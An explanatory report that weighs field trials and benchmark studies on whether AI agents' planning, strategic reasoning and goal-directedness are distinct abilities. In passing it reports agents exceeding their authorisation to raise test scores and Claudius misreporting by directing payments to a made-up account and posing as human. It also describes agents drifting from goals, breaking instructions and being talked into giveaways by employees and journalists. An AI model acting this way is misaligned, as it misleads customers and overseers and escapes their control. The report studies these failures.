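None of these is clearly a failure of long-term planning, which a one-month trial could hardly test. Claudius tracked its stock and reordered when it ran low. It also followed an employee's suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order.

Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances, but it gave in to customers mainly on questions of money. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree. If so, Claudius may have been quite effective at pursuing a different goal, pleasing its customers.

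Some failures don't fall under any of the three abilities. For a time Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it began to act as if it were human, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

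### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results in the second phase, with weekly losses largely eliminated. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic had also given Claudius new tools. It could now always see what it had paid for its stock, keep records on customers and suppliers, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check the price and delivery time before replying to requests for new products. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considers this procedure one of the most effective changes.

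If that is right, it supports the first explanation of the metal-cube losses. Claudius could already search the web in the first phase but often didn't before naming a price, and a checklist helped it use that ability. However, the newer models and better search tools may have contributed as much as the checklist.

Another change was to give Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash, and notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

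The two agents also drifted from their goal without anyone pushing them. On some nights they exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompts eventually reduced this.

Claudius remained easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the new boss, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a particular choice. Claudius believed it, then announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual CEO. This is fairly clear evidence of weak strategic reasoning, because anyone who asked what the employee had to gain from the claim would have been more suspicious. Another mistake came from not knowing the law rather than from misreading a person. Both agents were about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law banned such deals.

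Claudius showed a similar weakness in a trial outside Anthropic. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded it to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. At Anthropic, employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so profits would have risen even if Claudius hadn't improved. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would have shown how much the model and the tools each contributed.

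### A three-year lease

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the goods, set the prices, and interviewed and hired staff. People still greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

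Journalists could visit this shop, so the evidence doesn't depend entirely on the company running it. They reported early mistakes, including muddled staff schedules and large orders the shop didn't need, such as the candles in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Over-ordering is more direct evidence about planning than most of what happened in the office shop, because it uses up cash that a shop may need later. But Luna may have misjudged what customers wanted rather than planned badly. The reports date from the shop's first weeks, too early to show whether Luna learned from the mistake.

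### Agents bargaining for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual among field trials because it included a randomized comparison. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about belongings they wanted to sell, things they might buy and their preferred prices. Each employee's agent then had a week and $100 to trade with the other agents without consulting the employee. The agents could propose any terms in ordinary language. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

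Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, and only one led to real exchanges. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants did not know which copy was real, or that the models differed.

Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Across all the deals, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the average price of about $20, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

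It's less clear how much of the advantage came from strategic reasoning. To bargain well, an agent has to estimate how much the other side will pay and set its offers to match, but it also helps to know what an item is worth. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. Much of that gap was already in the asking prices, before either agent had any reply to interpret. Opus may also have been better at finding keen buyers, which Anthropic acknowledges could inflate the price difference.

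In this trial, an agent's model affected prices more clearly than its instructions did. Agents told to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic controlled for their owners' higher asking prices. The comparison between instructions is weaker than the one between models because participants chose their own instructions.

Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. People rated their deals as equally fair with either model, averaging 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus. With so few people, that could be chance, or some of them may have noticed the disadvantage.

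Project Deal shows that stronger models can have an advantage in bargaining with other agents over real goods. It provides little evidence about long-term planning, because each deal was brief and hardly affected the next one.

### Two unpublished research questions

Research requires better planning, because a poor choice on the first day can waste the rest of the week. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for analysing tables was built to handle.

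Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its running costs, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. For each question, someone who had co-written the human paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The reviewers scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

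The agents failed mainly in choosing what to work on. Both began with ideas that the original authors found reasonable, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the time supporting a negative result. One reviewer said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

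They also made poor use of criticism. An automated reviewer in the set-up never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again, although they had the time and the tools. They had made plans and could carry out the steps, but they didn't change the overall plan when it was failing, and a sustained strategy requires that.

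Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their papers fell short of the standard they were aiming for. This looks like low goal-directedness in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the agents could check their budgets at any time and were encouraged to use them. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents instead misjudged how much they could do in the hours available. An agent that sees no useful way to spend more money may stop early even if it is trying hard.

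They also report instruction drift. Both papers broke the page limit, and only one agent used the paid review service it had been told to use. This finding is harder to interpret because the harness bug forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and the agents lost some of their accumulated context with each restart. The rule about exploration was also less strict than it sounds, since another agent could approve ending exploration early.

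Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness to check whether the original harness had caused the poor result. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a better dataset than Opus had used, but its experiments were too small and produced nothing new. The harness bug therefore can't explain the main result, though the study covers only two questions.

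The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They published the reviews so that others could check their judgement. Their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or had become stuck on their first ideas.

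The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. But an agent can strongly pursue a goal other than the one its developers intended. In 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, hundreds of other agents persistently pursued better test scores by going far beyond what they were authorised to do.

### Research agents inside OpenAI

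Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole projects, whereas researchers inside AI companies mostly give them parts of a project and supervise the work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that the claim is based on the company's own metrics.

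By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. This measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities, so the figures mostly describe work whose direction a person had already chosen. The small share doesn't show that the agents can't plan, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it.

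Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so OpenAI's success rates overstate what agents do alone. In October, agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of this length. If humans still intervened in over half of those successes, agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks alone.

Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, for example if a researcher changed their mind about what they wanted. But OpenAI says that agents still require significant steering, especially on complex tasks. Recording why people intervened would show whether agents usually needed a correction to their plan, a reminder of the goal or just a password.

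The success rates have other limits. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the result was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a rising success rate, judged by a language model, on open-ended coding sessions.

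Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to become self-sustaining. One reason, according to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is that agents in OpenAI's data automate only short pieces of the research process. In a later post, Naam reads OpenAI's newer figures as further support. From June to October, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted.

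This reading depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. OpenAI estimates that its agents still succeeded on nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so a short 80% horizon is better evidence that agents are unreliable than that they can't sustain work on long tasks.

Noahpinion also quotes a report in which METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research progress. The report relies on non-public data. Even if the guess is right, it is compatible with Naam's point about short pieces of work, because agents that need frequent direction can still make researchers much faster.

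## Statistical evidence on whether the abilities are separate

Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test with published scores) usually do well on others too. A single general ability may produce most of the scores, or models may have distinct abilities that improved together because developers worked on all of them. A 2026 study of fairly small models found signs of two separate abilities within planning. But no published study appears to have measured planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness together in enough models to show whether they are separate.

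### One ability, or several that improved together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the two possibilities the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In a contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

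Suppose every AI company had one team training its model on planning problems and another training it on games, and each team raised its score by about 20 points a year. Across models from several years, planning and game scores would correlate almost perfectly, even if neither team's work raised the other's score.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the extreme form of each view. The first is that every benchmark measures its own ability and scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. The second is that a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. The first is clearly false for language models, but abilities can be correlated and still be distinct, as height and weight are.

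Correlations are most informative among models of similar age and size. If one ability explains their scores, models that plan equally well should also be about equally good at anticipating rivals. Interventions are better evidence. If training greatly improves a model's planning but leaves its strategic reasoning unchanged, a single ability is a poor explanation. The same is true if one of two models is reliably better at planning and the other at strategic reasoning. A gap between one model's scores, such as 80% on one test and 40% on another, is much weaker evidence because the second test may be harder.

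### The case for a general factor

The most careful recent evidence for a general factor comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. One dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and a standard check that compares the data with random numbers supported keeping only that dimension.

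Other analyses broadly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one dimension accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, though it took its scores from the same leaderboard as Zhu. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the largest dimension accounted for almost 70%, but up to three dimensions were larger than chance would produce. In Epoch AI's own collection, the largest dimension accounted for about half, and a much smaller second dimension was of borderline significance.

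Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's time-horizon data, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and GPT-2 XL would score lower on almost any test.

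Zhu therefore adjusted every score for the model's release date. The main dimension's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of this fall is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −5 to 33 points). One dimension still dominated after the adjustment. Greater training compute could also raise all of a model's scores together, and it varies even among models released in the same month. Zhu could adjust for compute in only 58 models, where doing so didn't reduce the main dimension's share any further.

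The check that kept one dimension could easily have missed a smaller second one. With 96 configurations, a second dimension had to explain about 13% of the variation to pass, and the largest candidate explained about 8%. Zhu's other test, which was more sensitive, predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models, while three dimensions explained 81%. This improvement is small but larger than chance would explain, at least with the linear methods, which predicted best. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. A general score therefore captures most of what these benchmarks measure, but probably not all of it.

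Even a very dominant dimension needn't be a single ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) takes this point from a century of argument over human intelligence tests. A general factor can usefully summarise scores without causing them. Scores also correlate when different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills, and language models also learn from much the same text. Krakauer finds that the main dimension's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. This might suggest growing specialisation, but the comparison rests on eight models in one period and four in the other, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

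The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that one earlier analysis of 29 models found three correlated factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), while another found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too narrow a range of abilities.

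The range of Zhu's twelve benchmarks is a serious limitation here. They cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts, following instructions, and professional or agentic work. None requires a model to outwit a rival, and none measures how hard a model tries separately from what it can do. A general factor in these scores is a good reason to expect planning and strategic reasoning to be correlated, but it provides very little evidence about goal-directedness.

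### Eight kinds of planning question

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities within planning. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about formal planning problems, split evenly into eight kinds. Some ask which actions are possible now or what a given action would change. Others ask which facts could ever become true, which actions could never become possible, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. A program checks the answers.

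The models came from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families and had 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered in three ways: directly, after reasoning in writing, and as an agent that kept scratch files of the situations it had explored.

Huang and colleagues then fitted item response models, which psychologists developed for educational tests. In the simplest one, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $b$, and the chance of a correct answer is

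$$p = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If planning is one ability, this formula should predict who gets which question right about as well as a more complicated one. Huang and colleagues compared the one-ability formula with formulas that give each test-taker two, three or four abilities.

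### Abilities that add and abilities that multiply

The multiplicative model is one way to describe how two abilities combine. It applies when a question requires both abilities and the two are independent. If an AI model has a 0.9 chance of handling one component of a question and a 0.3 chance of handling the other, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

In an additive model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. The model adds the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds. For example, chances of 0.9 and 0.3 are odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, which multiply to 27 to 7, a chance of about 0.79.

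The difference matters for anyone trying to improve an AI model. If training raises the stronger component from 0.9 to 0.99, the multiplicative model's prediction rises only from 0.27 to about 0.30, while the additive model's prediction rises from 0.79 to 0.98.

Huang and colleagues wrote the two models with two abilities as

$$p_{\text{additive}} = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - d) \qquad p_{\text{multiplicative}} = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

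where $d$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are difficulties. To compare them, they hid some of the answers and checked how well each model predicted them. A lower prediction error is better.

| Model | Prediction error | Hidden answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, additive | 0.353 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, multiplicative | 0.325 | 86.1% |
| Three abilities, multiplicative | 0.321 | 86.2% |
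| Four abilities, multiplicative | 0.319 | 86.3% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that planning draws on two abilities and that strength in one can't fully offset weakness in the other. If the two abilities multiply, most of the improvement comes with the second.

The table supports a second ability better than it supports this claim about offsetting. In their additive formula, the two abilities enter every question as the same sum, so a model with abilities of 3 and 0 gets exactly the same predictions as one with 0 and 3. A sum is a single number, which means that the additive model is really the one-ability model with extra parameters. It could hardly have done much better. A fairer version would give each question its own weights, so that some questions depended mostly on one ability and some on the other:

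$$p = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)$$

Until someone fits this version to the same answers, it will be unclear whether each question requires both abilities or different questions depend on different ones.

Huang and colleagues also relied on two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which score a statistical model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. Both favoured two multiplicative abilities. But BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and the published figures imply a sample size of nine, the number of AI models. With a sample size of ten or more, BIC would have favoured a single ability. The study had 27 test-takers, because it counted each AI model once for each of three ways of answering, and about 28,000 answers. Using either number as the sample size would have reversed BIC's result. The hidden answers are therefore better evidence for the second ability,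 although they came from AI models and questions already in the data. Predicting the answers of a new AI model would be a harder test.

### What improved with size and reasoning

Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning, which is working out what is possible now and what an action would change, and structural enumeration, which is working out what can ever happen and what every successful plan must pass through. An agent running the clothes shop would use operational reasoning to work out that ordering coats reduces the bank balance today, and structural enumeration to work out that no sequence of orders placed after mid-October can bring in coats by early December.

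The next table shows how each ability changed with model size and the way the model answered. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of handling that component by about 2.7.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, per unit of its logarithm | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning in writing, compared with answering directly | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Working as an agent with scratch files, compared with answering directly | +1.97 | −1.19 |

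This contrast is between abilities estimated from the fitted model, not between scores, and Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for the changes. Larger models evidently improved on some structural questions. Accuracy averaged 29% on questions about which facts could become true, but Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models, got 57% right when it reasoned first. In the multiplicative model, this gain comes from operational reasoning, which these questions also require. On the hardest kind of question, where the task was to identify an action that can never become possible, accuracy averaged only 3%, so there was little chance to see any improvement.

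Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and compared each model's verdicts with those of probes that read its activations. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, so the activations contained useful information that the model didn't express. The gap was especially large for questions about what an action changes, where the probes were right 88% of the time.

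On two of the three kinds of structural question, the probes scored only about 58%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may largely lack this ability, rather than having it and failing to use it. That would explain why better prompts helped inconsistently. But the information may instead be present in a form that a simple probe can't read.

### Giving the model a list of what is possible

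Huang and colleagues used a planning program to list which facts were reachable and gave the list to Qwen3.5-27B. The model's accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because its program described the problem incorrectly. A false list also lowered accuracy, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. The model could evidently use a correct list but could not reliably produce one.

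With the complete list of reachable facts, the estimate for structural enumeration rose and the estimate for operational reasoning didn't clearly change. Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern. This doesn't show that the two abilities are separate, because the list would make questions about reachable facts easier even if planning were a single ability, without making the model a better planner. Qwen's scores on the other two kinds of structural question also barely changed, going from 54% to 52% on one and from 7% to 10% on the other.

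Another intervention, having the model analyse its failed attempts and try again, raised the estimates for both operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Structural enumeration therefore responds more to general help than the figures for size and reasoning suggest.

The largest model in the study is also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, the best of which solve about as many new planning tasks as specialised planners. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have abilities that the ones they tested lack. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly at Sokoban, where a plan can reach a dead end, so some of this weakness may persist. But the split they found is within planning. No question involved a rival or gave the model a reason to abandon its goal, so the study can't show whether planning is separate from strategic reasoning or goal-directedness.

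### Training on games and testing on mathematics

Training a model on one task and testing it on others is a better intervention, and some results favour a shared ability. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models trained by playing zero-sum games against improving versions of themselves, and their performance on eight reasoning benchmarks rose by up to 10%. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that training a small Qwen model on chess also improved its coding, mathematics and logic. *Stratagem* (2026) found that gains from a newer method of training on games carried over to mathematics, general reasoning and code.

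These results make it hard to argue that strategic reasoning is entirely separate from other reasoning. They don't show that it is the same ability as long-term planning, because the benchmarks test mathematics, code and logic, not orders whose benefits come months later. Models may also learn habits from games that are useful for almost any task, such as listing the possible cases and calculating the average payoff. A model could learn these habits and still be poor at anticipating a particular opponent.

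Models also differ in strengths and weaknesses that a single score doesn't show. Epoch AI called its second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. These models did better on agentic tasks than their general score predicted, and worse on mathematics and vision. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that their advantage in software has lasted, while their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking.

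Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures such gaps by calculating separate scores for different domains on the scale of Epoch's general capability index. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These scores are useful for describing a model's relative strengths and weaknesses, but the differences among leading models are usually small compared with the progress they have all made.

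There is less evidence that the three abilities themselves are separate. In the card-game tournament, one dimension explained much of the variation and a second could have arisen by chance. In the football simulation, some models rose sharply in the ranking and others fell when they had to compete with one another in a shared league. Separate planning and strategic abilities would produce opposite shifts like these, but the shared league ran only once.

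The evidence for a separate ability is strongest for goal-directedness. In the block-building tests, models that were good at a subtask weren't always highly goal-directed, and encouragement alone improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers. This evidence is still incomplete, because nobody measured whether the encouragement also improved Gemini's scores on separate tests of planning or strategic reasoning.

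### A fair test, as an illustration

A fair test would vary the demands on each ability independently within the same task. To illustrate, the following design uses the clothes shop, with one easy and one hard setting for each ability. All its results are invented.

| What varies | Easy setting | Hard setting | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Coats arrive two days after the order | Coats arrive after eight weeks | Share of seasonal orders with the right date and quantity |
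| The rival's responsiveness | The rival's prices come from a recording | The rival sees the agent's prices and responds | Share of price decisions that are a best response |
| Pressure on the goal | Emails about unrelated matters | Emails urging the agent to grow sales at a loss | Share of decisions that serve profit, among those the agent gets right when asked |

The settings should differ in nothing else. The agent takes the same number of steps whether coats take two days or eight weeks, so a longer horizon doesn't also mean a longer text and more chances to make mistakes. The recorded prices come from earlier games against the responsive rival, so they look realistic but don't respond to what the agent does. Both sets of emails are the same length.

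The main score would be how often each model reaches a profit target. In each version of the shop, the target would be the same fraction of what a strong reference program earns there. The next table shows these success rates as percentages. Models A, B and C show what could happen if the abilities were separate, and D, E and F show what could happen if they were a single ability.

| Version of the shop | A | B | C | D | E | F |
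|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything easy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 73 |
| Only the horizon is hard | 50 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 62 | 38 |
| Only the rival is hard | 90 | 50 | 90 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| Only the pressure is hard | 90 | 90 | 50 | 88 | 73 | 50 |
| Everything hard | 41 | 41 | 41 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

Model A is weak at planning, B at strategic reasoning, and C at keeping to its goal. The hardest version requires all three abilities, so each model's chance of success is the product of its chances on each ability, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. All three models get the same result there for different reasons, so only their results on the other versions show which ability is weak.

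D, E and F have abilities of 3, 2 and 1. Their success rates come from the one-ability formula, with a difficulty of 0 for the easy version, 1.5 for the long horizon, 2 for the responsive rival and 1 for the pressure. The difficulty of the hardest version is the sum of these. Every model succeeds less often with the rival than with the pressure, and in every version D succeeds more often than E, which succeeds more often than F.

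Real models might well rank mostly the same in every version, with a few pairs that reliably change places. Detecting this would take many more runs than most business simulations have had. About 20 runs per version would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 50% versus 90%, but detecting a difference of 70% versus 80% would take about 300. The models should also have similar release dates, and researchers should run them all in the same harness.

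Two settings for each ability may be too few, because the results reveal little about a model that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem. It rates each question's difficulty on many separate scales. A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions that are no harder on any other scale. In the shop, researchers could lengthen the delivery time in steps, while keeping the recorded rival and the neutral emails, until the agent succeeded half the time. Doing the same for the rival and the pressure would give each model three separate measurements.

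The test should also include training, because telling the agent the right order date would help with late orders whether or not the abilities are separate. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of tasks with a long horizon and 40% of tasks with a responsive rival. Researchers then train one copy on long horizons with recorded rivals, using different goods and prices from those in the test, and its success rate on long-horizon tasks rises to 75%. If its success rate against the responsive rival rises only to 42%, the training improved something specific to planning. If that rate rises to 68%, most of the improvement is shared between planning and strategic reasoning.

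The effect may not be the same in both directions, so a second copy should train on responsive rivals with short delivery times. Anticipating a rival's next several moves requires some planning, so training on rivals could improve planning even if training on planning did little for strategic reasoning.
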